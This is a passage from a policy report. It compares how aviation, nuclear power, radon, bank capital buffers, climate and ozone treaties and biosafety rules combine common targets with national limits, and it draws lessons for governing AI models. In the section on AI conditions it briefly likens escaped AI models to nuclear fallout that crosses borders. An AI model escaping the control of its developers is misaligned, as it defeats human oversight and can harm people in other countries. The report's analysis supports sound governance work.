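Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, even though airlines now fly far more. ICAO's audit report shows far fewer accidents than would have occurred at the best rate achieved before the audits began. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the comparison cannot show how much the audits contributed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, an older ICAO report found that audit scores correlate with accident rates. This is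 also weak evidence that audits reduce accidents, since rich countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft.

Aviation safety results for 2025 depend on what is counted. ICAO recorded 85 accidents, down from 95, of which four were fatal, down from ten. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents, of which eight were fatal. One reason for the difference is that IATA includes charter flights and leaves out accidents that injure people without seriously damaging the aircraft. Even eighty years after the Chicago Convention, a government that quoted an accident rate would still have to say whose definition it was using.

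### Nuclear power's advisory targets

A group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set the common numerical target for reactors in *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*, revised in 1999. No treaty contains the target, which is that severe core damage should happen less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and once in 100,000 at new ones. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) The world has about 420 operating reactors. If each one just met the target for existing plants, one would suffer core damage about every 24 years. Under the target for new plants, the interval would be about 240 years.

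Each national regulator chooses its own goals:

| Source of the goal | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's advisory group | 1 in 10,000 (existing plants); 1 in 100,000 (new plants) | A large release at least ten times rarer than core damage (existing plants) |
| United States | 1 in 10,000 (existing and new plants) | Large release: 1 in 1,000,000 (new plants) |
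| Canada | 1 in 100,000 (new plants) | Large release: 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 (new plants) | Large release: 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Large release: 1 in 1,000,000 |
| United Kingdom | No current goal | Accident that kills 100 or more: at most 1 in 100,000 a year, ideally 1 in 10,000,000 |

The American goal for new reactors allows core damage ten times as often as the Canadian and Finnish goals do. The practical difference is smaller, because companies now design reactors to do much better than any of these goals. Canada, Finland and Japan use the same measure for a large release, 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium, so their goals for releases are easier to compare.

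The American regulator derived its goals in roughly the way that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. In 1986 it set a risk threshold for people who live near a plant. Their chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents. That chance was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the threshold was about 5 in 10 million a year. The regulator then chose a core damage frequency for engineers to work with, low enough to keep the risk below this threshold. These figures are goals that guide the regulator's rules, and a plant doesn't break the law simply by missing one.

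No country can confirm from experience that its reactors meet the stricter goals. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. This suggests a rate of about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, but the true rate could plausibly be from one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. Confirming a rate below one per 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or some 700 years with today's number of reactors.

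Regulators therefore rely on calculations that estimate the risk of core damage by multiplying the probabilities of the failures that could together cause it. These calculations can omit important failures. Japanese estimates before 2011 mainly covered faults inside the plant and did not adequately account for tsunamis. They also assessed each reactor separately, but the tsunami at Fukushima led to three meltdowns at the same site. A country could have met the common target on paper and still have been in serious danger.

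### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The main treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, has been in force since 1996 and contains no numerical limits. It requires governments to have an independent regulator, license their plants, prepare for emergencies and assess safety throughout a plant's life. They must make all reasonably practicable improvements to old plants, and close any plant they cannot improve. But a government may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when it decides how soon to close a plant.

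Every three years, each government submits a report on its own plants. The other governments send written questions about it and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. They can criticise a country, but the treaty has no sanctions for poor safety. Some parties have not submitted reports or attended meetings. IAEA teams also inspect plants and review regulators, but only by invitation. After Fukushima, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency review the safety of one reactor in ten, chosen at random, but governments kept the reviews voluntary.

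In 2013 Switzerland proposed strengthening the treaty with an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time, and applying the same objective to improvements at existing plants. The proposal went to a diplomatic conference in February 2015. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different versions of the treaty. Owners of old reactors might also have faced expensive changes.

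The conference could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead. The declaration contains much the same objective, but it is not legally binding, and existing plants need only make improvements that are reasonably practicable. Governments report on their progress at the regular review meetings. The EU had already made a similar objective binding on its members in 2014. EU countries, which share courts and a legislature, could therefore agree to more than the world as a whole, even though some depended heavily on nuclear power and others opposed it.

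The Swiss proposal is perhaps the closest precedent for trying to turn a common AI target into a binding limit after a disaster. It failed less than four years after three meltdowns, when every government knew what an accident could do.

### Nuclear accidents that cross borders

Austria has had the strictest possible limit on nuclear power since 1978, when voters narrowly rejected the country's only completed plant and parliament banned nuclear electricity. Eight years later, fallout from Chernobyl, about 1,000 kilometres away, made Austria one of the most contaminated countries outside the Soviet Union. The British government restricted the sale of sheep from thousands of farms because of the fallout and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

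The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident for two days, and by then monitors at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had negotiated one treaty that requires states to notify others of an accident with possible cross-border effects and another on emergency assistance. Other treaties make the operator of a plant liable for damage abroad, usually up to a fixed amount. The Soviet Union had not joined them and paid its neighbours no compensation.

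The regime thus helps countries respond to a foreign accident, but gives them little power to prevent one. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a government that plans a reactor must consult neighbouring countries that the reactor could affect, but they cannot veto it. Lithuania strongly opposed the plant that Belarus built about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. It complained under a separate treaty on environmental assessment, whose members found in 2019 that Belarus had not properly justified its choice of site. The first reactor began supplying electricity in 2020. Lithuania stopped buying Belarusian electricity, which cost Belarus some revenue but did not protect people in Vilnius from an accident.

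The EU had more success with countries that wanted to join it. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership, and the EU helped to pay for the closures. Belarus was not seeking membership, so it had no such reason to give way.

Nuclear power therefore suggests that states sometimes keep national limits even when the harm can cross borders. Governments kept control over reactors despite Chernobyl because they cared about energy and sovereignty. But even in a severe accident, the country with the reactor usually suffers most, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. By contrast, the home state of an AI developer may bear only a few per cent of the harm a model causes.

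### Radiation doses and radon

Radiation protection separates the science from the choice of a limit more clearly than aviation or nuclear power does. A UN scientific committee reviews the evidence on how radiation affects health. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, makes recommendations based on that evidence, and the IAEA uses them in its safety standards. National authorities then decide what the law requires. All of these bodies measure doses in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches.

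For some situations the ICRP recommends a band within which authorities should choose a reference level, a point above which they should plan to reduce exposure. They should reduce it below that level too where this is reasonable. The band is 20 to 100 millisieverts during an emergency, and 1 to 20 millisieverts a year for living with contamination afterwards. After Fukushima, Japan used 20 millisieverts a year to decide which additional areas to evacuate and later as one condition for letting people return, with 1 millisievert as a long-term aim. The ICRP's band did not settle whether 20 millisieverts was right for children, and many parents objected when the government used it as a guide for school playgrounds.

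Countries can ignore the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Since the early 1990s, the ICRP has advised that workers exposed to radiation should receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. The EU adopted that level, but the United States still allows 50 millisieverts a year, and the ICRP cannot make it lower the limit. Most of these workers in the United States receive far less than the legal limit.

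Indoor radon is the clearest small example of a common target with national limits. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into buildings and causes lung cancer. A detector that costs little can measure it in becquerels per cubic metre, which is the number of radioactive decays per second in a cubic metre of air. In 2009 the World Health Organization recommended a national reference level of 100, or at most 300 where a country could not achieve 100. A 2013 EU directive then barred member states from choosing a reference level above 300 for homes. National choices for existing homes include:

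| Country | Level at which householders should act (becquerels per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| Denmark, Netherlands | 100 |
| United States | About 150 |
| Ireland, Sweden, United Kingdom, Canada | 200 |
| Czech Republic, France, Germany, Spain | 300 |

Each EU member state may set its level below the EU maximum to give more protection. Geology explains part of the variation between countries. An average Dutch home has about 20 becquerels of radon per cubic metre and an average Czech home more than 100, so a level of 100 would require many more repairs in the Czech Republic. The two governments could choose different levels even if they cared equally about preventing lung cancer.

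The differences matter for health. Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies in 2005 and found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for each additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre. On that estimate, someone in a home at 300 has about 28% more risk than someone in a home at 100. The added danger is greatest for smokers, because their risk is already much higher. But radon in Dutch homes does not harm people in the Czech Republic, or vice versa, so neither country has much reason to object to the other's choice.

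The unit for radon also helped when the science changed. In the 2010s the ICRP raised its estimate of the dose people receive from radon, so living at 300 becquerels per cubic metre now corresponds to about 14 millisieverts a year instead of 10. Countries could keep their detectors and reference levels while they considered whether to become stricter. An AI target based on a test score would have the same advantage if estimates of harm changed.

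The measured results are mixed. Finland tightened its building rules in 2004, and Hannu Arvela and colleagues later found about a third less radon in new houses than in those built shortly before. Existing homes are harder to deal with, because most reference levels are advice to owners, who may never test or may decide not to pay for repairs. The EU can't easily make homeowners reduce radon, although it can take governments to court for failing to put the directive into law.

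In some countries, even full compliance with a radon limit would not prevent most of the harm. Radon contributes to about 1,100 deaths a year in Britain, and Alastair Gray and colleagues estimated in 2009 that more than 85% of them result from levels below 100 becquerels per cubic metre. This is because far more people live in homes with low levels than in homes with high ones. A limit aimed at the worst cases can miss most of the total harm, much as a limit based on the simulated network attack would miss most of the estimated losses from AI-assisted fraud.

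### Which of these conditions AI meets

National discretion was easier to live with where countries had a settled unit, a long accident record, harm that stayed mostly at home, and inspectors. None of the three fields had all four in full:

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Indoor radon | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled unit | Mostly, though definitions of an accident differ | Partly; core damage frequency comes from models | Yes | For some cyber tests, but not for biological weapons |
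| Long record of harm | Yes, worldwide | Long, but with few major accidents | Yes | No |
| Harm falls mostly on the country that chose the limit | Often, and other countries can refuse the aircraft | Usually the largest share, but not all of it | Yes | For faulty local services, but not for the most serious dangers |
| Inspection | National regulators and international audits | National regulators; international visits by invitation | Cheap detectors | In a few countries, often with the developer's consent |

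AI has a partly developed unit for measuring risk, and inspection is just beginning. There is almost no record of serious AI accidents, and many of the worst potential harms would spread beyond the country that allowed the model.

Different AI risks resemble risks in different fields. A biased benefits system is like radon, because the harm stays within one country. A closed model is more like a foreign airline, because country B can refuse to let the developer sell access there, although a model is harder to keep out than an aeroplane. Open weights, contagious pathogens and escaped models are closer to fallout, because country B could ban them as completely as Austria banned reactors and still be harmed by them. Unlike a reactor, they can also spread from the place where they were made.

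Inspection is probably the condition that governments could improve fastest, since it depends mainly on money, trained people and legal access to models. An accident record takes longer to build, but governments can start without waiting for disasters. Aviation regulators learn from near-collisions, and ICAO's latest targets cover serious incidents as well as accidents. The AI equivalent would be shared reports of events such as the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody died.

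## Common targets and national limits in banking, climate policy and modified organisms

A government's lax decision about bank lending, greenhouse gases or modified organisms can easily harm other countries. The international agreements in these fields all leave some decisions to national governments, but they differ in what happens when a government is careless.

### How the Basel capital buffer works

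The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank regulators from the main economies. Its standards have no legal force until each member writes them into its own law. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee designed the countercyclical capital buffer, which Mehta later adapted for AI. Under this rule, banks build up extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) while lending is booming, and regulators let them use it when the boom ends.

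Each country's authority sets a rate, normally between 0 and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. (These are its loans and other assets, with the riskier ones counted more heavily.) The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives every authority the same starting point, which is how far private debt has risen above its long-run trend:

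Gap = (private credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend

Private credit covers all borrowing by households and companies, including loans from abroad and from lenders that are not banks, because a bank can suffer in a credit boom that it did not cause. The suggested rate is 0 if the gap is below 2 percentage points and 2.5% if it is above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

Suggested rate = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

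Suppose households and companies owe 130% of GDP and the trend is 122%. The gap is 8 percentage points, so the suggested rate is 1.875%. European authorities set rates in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, so an authority following the guide would choose 1.75% or 2%.

The Committee chose this indicator after comparing it with bank profits, loan losses, house prices and several others as warnings of past crises. It can still mislead, because GDP may fall faster than debt in a recession, which widens the gap even though nobody is borrowing more. The national authority therefore makes the final decision. It should publish the gap and explain its decision, but the gap does not need to "play a dominant role" under the current text, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026).

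Authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to a year ahead, while a cut takes effect immediately. A bank that falls short of the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and other payouts, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* page.

### Making foreign banks follow the local rate

A strict national rate achieves less if foreign banks are exempt from it. *Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) measured this effect using the capital requirements that British regulators set for individual banks long before the buffer existed. When regulators raised these requirements, British banks and the local subsidiaries of foreign banks lent less. But the British branches of foreign banks, which the rules did not cover, lent more, offsetting about a third of the tightening.

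Reciprocity closes most of this gap. The country where the borrower is sets the rate, and the foreign bank's home regulator makes the bank apply it. Take a bank whose home country, A, has a rate of 0. Of its €100 billion in risk-weighted loans, €60 billion are in A and €40 billion are in Ireland, where the rate has been 1.5% since June 2024, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Countercyclical Capital Buffer* page. The bank's own rate is an average, weighted by where it lends:

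0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 1.5% = 0.6%

The bank must hold €600 million in extra capital, as much as an Irish bank would hold for the same Irish loans. Country A can keep its rate of 0 for loans at home.

A home regulator may also demand more than the host country does, but should not demand less. If the Irish authorities thought A's rate was dangerously low, they could make Irish banks hold 2% against their loans in A. This would protect Irish banks from bad loans there, but A's own banks could still fail, and the resulting recession could reach Ireland through trade.

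The international standard requires reciprocity only up to 2.5%, which may be too low in a severe boom. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) cites a Bank of England analysis suggesting that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007. At 5%, other countries would have had to enforce only half of the British rate. Some would have enforced more; Australia, for example, makes its banks match foreign rates above 2.5% too. By November 2024 no authority had set a rate above 2.5%, so nobody knows how well reciprocity would work beyond that level.

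Banks can also reduce the effect of a higher rate by buying credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In *Banks and capital requirements*, Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026) found that banks bought more of these swaps on loans to firms in countries that had raised their buffers. A swap can reduce the capital a bank needs, but it moves the risk to the seller, who may not be subject to the buffer.

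### How authorities used their freedom

European authorities have hardly followed the common indicator. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund (2025) compared the rates EU countries, Norway and Iceland set between 2015 and 2023 with the rates the Basel guide suggested. The indicator explained only about 5% of the variation in the rates these countries set.

In most of these countries, debt was so far below its trend that the guide rate was 0 at least three-quarters of the time. The authorities departed from this common indicator, but on average they were slightly stricter, with actual rates averaging 0.30% against 0.16% for the guide.

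When the pandemic struck in 2020, many authorities had little or no buffer to release, because no credit boom had led them to build one. This is probably the main reason several have since decided to keep a positive rate in normal times. The Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this policy or were adopting it, with target rates between 0.5% and 2%. In Döme and Sigmund's data, countries with such a policy set rates about one percentage point higher than the others. The Committee had not recommended this policy in 2010, but it accepted the change and now describes it in its guidance. Guided discretion therefore let some countries improve on the common rule without first persuading everyone else.

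Discretion may also leave room for pressure from banks. Döme and Sigmund found that rates were about 0.4 points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision, though the result was only weakly significant. Edge and Liang (2022) found that countries were more likely to raise the buffer if they had a strong financial stability committee, with its own tools and a voting procedure, but most countries had no such committee. Governments responded to rapid credit growth, but the gap itself made no significant difference.

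Döme and Sigmund calculate that if the guide had existed and been binding before the financial crisis, EU banks would have had up to €287 billion more capital at the end of 2006. EU governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. Comparing the two figures overstates the case for following the guide, because the Committee chose the indicator partly for how well it would have predicted that crisis. The comparison also assumes that banks had no capital to spare, and it adds together the figures for all the countries, although extra capital in one country's banks could not have covered losses in another's.

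### Grades for countries that depart from the standards

The buffer is a small part of the Basel standards, most of which are minimum requirements. The Basel Committee reviews whether members' rules match the standards. The reviews cover 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* page. The Committee grades each jurisdiction on a four-grade scale, overall and for each part of its rules.

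Two of the Basel Committee's most powerful members, the EU and the United States, had the worst grades of the jurisdictions reviewed by 2014. The Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) review graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. Eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules met the standard in full and four largely did, but the EU was too lenient in how it treated some loans to companies and governments. It also exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge, and that part of its rules received the lowest grade. The United States was "largely compliant" overall, although two of its 13 parts were materially non-compliant. American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime* reported that US rules were stricter than the standard in several areas. All the other jurisdictions reviewed by then were compliant, according to Bruegel's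 *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

The Committee cannot fine anyone, but its reviews have had some effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, counted 98 flaws in national rules and found that governments had dealt with most of them, though some were slow. The EU has largely kept its exemption for derivatives.

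A good grade also does not guarantee safety, because the reviews compare written rules with the standard. Switzerland's capital rules received the top grade in 2013. Ten years later Credit Suisse collapsed, days after the Swiss authorities confirmed that it met its capital requirements.

Delay has been harder to deal with than open departures. The final set of post-crisis rules was due in January 2023. By the end of September 2026, three-quarters of members had published all of them, but only 47% had put them fully into effect, according to the Basel Committee. American regulators published a proposal in 2023 and, after strong objections from banks, issued a new one in March 2026 (EY's *US Basel III Proposal*). Britain postponed its own rules to January 2027 to wait for more clarity about American plans (JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*). Neither country had rejected the standard,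 but the American delay gave Britain a reason to delay too, because their banks compete.

### Climate pledges that fall short of the goal

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines a collective goal with pledges that each country chooses. Governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government must submit a new pledge every five years, which should go further than its last one. The treaty sets no minimum size for a pledge and does not oblige a government to achieve it, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

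The pledges are too weak to meet the goal. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments fulfilled all their pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies. Full implementation would bring emissions in 2035 to about 15% below their 2019 level, but a 35% cut would be needed to be consistent with 2°C, and a 55% cut for 1.5°C. By the end of September 2025, months after the original deadline, only 60 parties, with 63% of the world's emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

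Still, when governments adopted the agreement, projections were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for some of the improvement, and no one can say how much of it would have happened without the agreement.

The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated that it would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. That is small for a country with more than a tenth of the world's emissions, and it doesn't account for other governments doing less because the United States has left. Cuts in other countries also still limit warming after one country leaves. A single withdrawal could do far more harm to an agreement on a danger that depends on the most permissive country.

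Other governments have begun to put some pressure on countries with weak climate policies. The EU has introduced a charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, based on the emissions from making them. A foreign steelmaker that pays for its emissions at home can deduct what it paid, which gives its government a reason to charge for emissions. The International Court of Justice also advised in July 2025 that governments are not completely free to set their own pledges, and that a state whose negligence damages the climate may owe compensation. The opinion is not binding, and the import charge is too new to judge.

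### The Montreal Protocol's binding phase-outs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with another pollutant that harms every country wherever it comes from. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed on binding limits for each chemical rather than setting a goal for the ozone layer and inviting pledges.

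| | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What is common | A limit on global warming | Dates by which each chemical must be phased out |
| What each country decides | The size and content of its pledge | How to meet the dates, and whether to go faster |
| Poorer countries | Choose their own pledges, with some financial help | Later dates, and a fund that pays the extra cost of complying |
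| Countries outside | No restrictions under the treaty | Members may not trade the chemicals with them |
| How the rules tighten | Each government revises its own pledge | Members can bring dates forward for everyone, if necessary by a two-thirds vote |
| Result | Projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries keep their pledges | About 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals phased out |

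Rich countries had to stop producing and using most CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The common rule set both deadlines, so a developing country had more time but could not decide to keep CFCs permanently.

The first version of the treaty required only a 50% cut in CFCs. As the science became clearer and substitutes improved, governments agreed to a complete phase-out and then brought the date forward. For chemicals already on the list, such an adjustment binds every member without a new round of ratification. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

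The trade ban made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that had not joined, and they restricted imports from those countries of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. In 1993, members decided that it was not feasible to extend the restrictions to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Customs officers could not have distinguished these from goods made without CFCs. Every UN member state eventually joined.

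The system has had one large violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The violation lasted several years, but foreign scientists could detect it without entering any factories.

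The treaty also had unusual advantages. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. American officials estimated in the 1980s that phasing out CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth many times the cost, even if no other country acted. A binding limit is much easier to negotiate when the largest producer would gain by adopting it alone.

### Modified crops and the right to refuse them

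The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, gives its 173 parties a shared method for assessing living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, but sets no common limit. Each party decides which organisms to let in. An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment. An assessor then identifies possible harms, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and recommends whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The importing country can require the exporter to carry out the assessment or pay for it.

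The government should normally decide within 270 days, and its silence does not count as consent. It may refuse if the evidence is incomplete, and it can consider social and economic effects, such as those on the livelihoods of small farmers. Crops shipped for food, animal feed or processing follow a simpler procedure. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export large amounts of modified crops, are not parties, but their exporters must still obey the importing country's law.

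This works reasonably well for labelled shipments but less well for seeds that people mix up or smuggle. In 2006, traces of an experimental rice that Bayer had inherited from American field trials turned up in commercial long-grain rice. Neither the United States nor the EU had approved it for sale when the contamination began. Importers demanded tests or stopped buying, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay American farmers up to $750 million. The importing countries could protect themselves at the border, but only after the rice had been traded for some time.

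National control worked less well in Brazil. In the late 1990s its courts blocked commercial planting of modified soybeans, while Argentina allowed it. Farmers in southern Brazil smuggled the seeds across the border and saved some of each harvest to plant again. By 2003 they were growing so much of this soy that the government allowed them to sell it, and a 2005 law created a permanent route to approval. Argentina's choice undermined Brazil's limit largely because Brazilian farmers wanted the seeds.

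The EU's rules for modified crops come closest to combining a common assessment with separate national limits. The EU's food safety authority assesses each crop for all members, and the EU decides whether to approve it. Since 2015, a member state has been able to forbid its farmers to grow an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. It may not base the ban on a risk assessment that contradicts the common one, so governments have to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what they want.

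Within months, seventeen countries and four regions used the new right to ban cultivation of the only modified crop then grown commercially, a type of maize. Spain and Portugal continued to grow it. A country that grows modified crops near a border must take steps to keep them from contaminating the fields of a neighbour that has banned them. This is manageable because most maize pollen falls close to the plant, so a strip of other crops can separate the fields.

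The right covers only cultivation, so a member state still has to let companies import and sell approved modified food and feed. The Commission proposed extending the right to these products in 2015, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal by a large majority, partly because separate national bans would have split the single market.

Supporters had also hoped that governments would stop blocking EU approvals once they could keep a crop out of their own fields, but the blocking continued, and the EU approved no new modified crop for cultivation in the following ten years. Governments that can opt out of a common decision may still vote against it, because they also care about its effects in other countries or how their voters will see it.

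### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that breaks the usual rule of inheritance. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of the offspring inherit it. If p is the share of gene copies in a population that carry the drive, and the copying never fails, the share in the next generation is:

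1 − (1 − p)²

If the drive's share starts at 1%, it rises to about 2% after one generation, 47% after six and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed the animal would stay at about 1%. The calculation assumes that animals mate at random and that the drive does not weaken its carriers or meet resistance. In reality the spread would be slower and might stop.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues used a drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile to collapse caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. As far as is publicly known, nobody has released a gene drive into the wild. If one country did, its neighbours could not keep the mosquitoes out. In 2019 Diana Huestis and colleagues reported catching malaria mosquitoes high above the Sahel, and estimated that the wind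 could carry them up to 300 kilometres in a night.

Something similar happened in 1952, when a retired French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits on his estate with the myxoma virus to get rid of the others. No government had approved the release. The disease killed about 90% of the wild rabbits in France within two years and spread to much of Europe, including Britain, and no government could reverse the release.

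The Cartagena Protocol was written mainly for shipments of modified organisms, such as seeds, and does little to control organisms that spread across borders unintentionally. A government that learns of such a movement must notify the countries it might affect, but by then the organism has already crossed. In 2018 the parties to the wider treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, called for caution, case-by-case assessments before any release and, where appropriate, efforts by researchers to get the consent of affected communities. These decisions are not binding and do not give a neighbouring government a veto.

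If ten countries share a mosquito population and nine want to use a gene drive, a veto by the tenth could keep malaria going in all of them. Some researchers are therefore trying to develop drives that stay local. Charleston Noble and colleagues, for example, have proposed a "daisy-chain" drive, which loses one of its parts every few generations and eventually stops spreading. If the design works in the wild, a country could use it with much less effect on its neighbours.

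### What could carry over to AI

Reciprocity could work for closed models. If country B restricted a model to vetted customers, the developers' home country, A, would require them to vet their customers in B, even though anyone in A could use the model. B would no longer have to rely on its own power over a foreign company. A home country could also be stricter than the host, as bank regulators can, and make its developers vet customers in a country that has no rules.

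A bank regulator wants to cover loans to local borrowers, and the bank knows where its borrowers are, but with AI the user and the victim may be in different countries. If a criminal in A uses the model to attack a hospital in B, applying B's limit to customers in B does not protect the hospital. A would have to apply B's limit to its own public, and if every country did the same for every other, the strictest limit would apply everywhere. Reciprocity can therefore stop foreign developers from undercutting B's rules, but not most of the harm that crosses the border.

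The right to refuse an import also suits closed models, and the Cartagena method of paying for assessments would help countries that cannot test a model themselves. The timetable would have to be much shorter, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5, and a government that took 270 days over each decision could fall two releases behind.

AI negotiators could borrow the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits. Tests go out of date quickly, as the simulated network attack has done, and negotiating a new treaty for each replacement would take far too long. Members could agree in advance that a two-thirds vote is enough to replace a test or lower a score. They could also give poorer countries later deadlines and money for testing. The protocol's trade ban would carry over only in part. Governments could ban the sale of access to models from countries outside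 the agreement, or the export of chips to those countries. But they would have the same trouble with products designed using those models as Montreal members had with clean circuit boards.

Verification would be harder for AI than in any of these fields. CFCs collect in the air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure them, and an auditor can check a bank's accounts. Secretly training or using a model leaves no such trace, although a very large data centre is difficult to hide. Mehta points out that the comparison with banking is also weak because a central bank can lend to banks and limit the damage when buffers fail, but nobody could limit the damage in a similar way after a dangerous AI system had spread.

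Open weights resemble a gene drive more than a bank loan or a shipment of seeds. They do not spread by themselves, but people copy them as readily as Brazilian farmers replanted soybeans. Reciprocity, import decisions and opt-outs work only while someone can still refuse or withdraw the product, which no one can do after the weights are released. If the home state has to decide before the release, governments must settle how much say other countries should have, since requiring every country's consent would let a single government block a model that the rest wanted. Developers could avoid some of these disputes by keeping the most dangerous abilities out of published weights, if they can find a way to do so that users cannot undo.

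## Whether countries would join, comply and enforce

Careful limits in the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers. If either government refused to set them, other countries would have to pressure it.

### Where the developers and computers are

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The EU has roughly 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch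 AI's database.

A few other countries control parts of the chip supply chain that both leaders need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. In theory, Taiwan and the Netherlands could demand careful AI limits in return for exports. But both rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to threaten it.

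The two home states are also large enough that much of the harm would fall on them. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output and China about a sixth. Suppose each country's share of losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks matches its share of output, and each government accepts $1 billion a year in harm at home from a model like Mythos Preview. On the central estimate by Anterola and colleagues, the United States would permit about 5.9% of the exposure that public access would create, and China about 8.7%. Both would allow access for vetted customers but not the public, as they would if they counted everyone's losses. But neither government has adopted such a limit, and both want the commercial and military benefits of stronger models.

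Other countries seem willing to join agreements that require little of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month included 111 countries that had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, allAfrica reported. A common target that required governments only to share test results and explain their decisions could probably attract many of these countries. But their signatures would add little protection if the two home states stayed out.

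### What home states and host states can do

A host state can refuse to let a developer sell access to a model, but it has little control over what the developer does elsewhere:

| Activity | Developer's home state | Host state |
|---|---|---|
| Training a dangerous model | Can forbid it | Can forbid it only in data centres on its own territory |
| Testing or using the model inside the laboratory | Can require isolation, audits or a halt | Can question the company and penalise its local business |
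| Publishing the weights | Can forbid it in advance | Can forbid local companies to use them, but cannot stop copying |
| Offering a service worldwide | Can restrict it everywhere | Can restrict it at home |
| Using the model in local hospitals and banks | Can cut off a closed model | Can forbid it and inspect for it |

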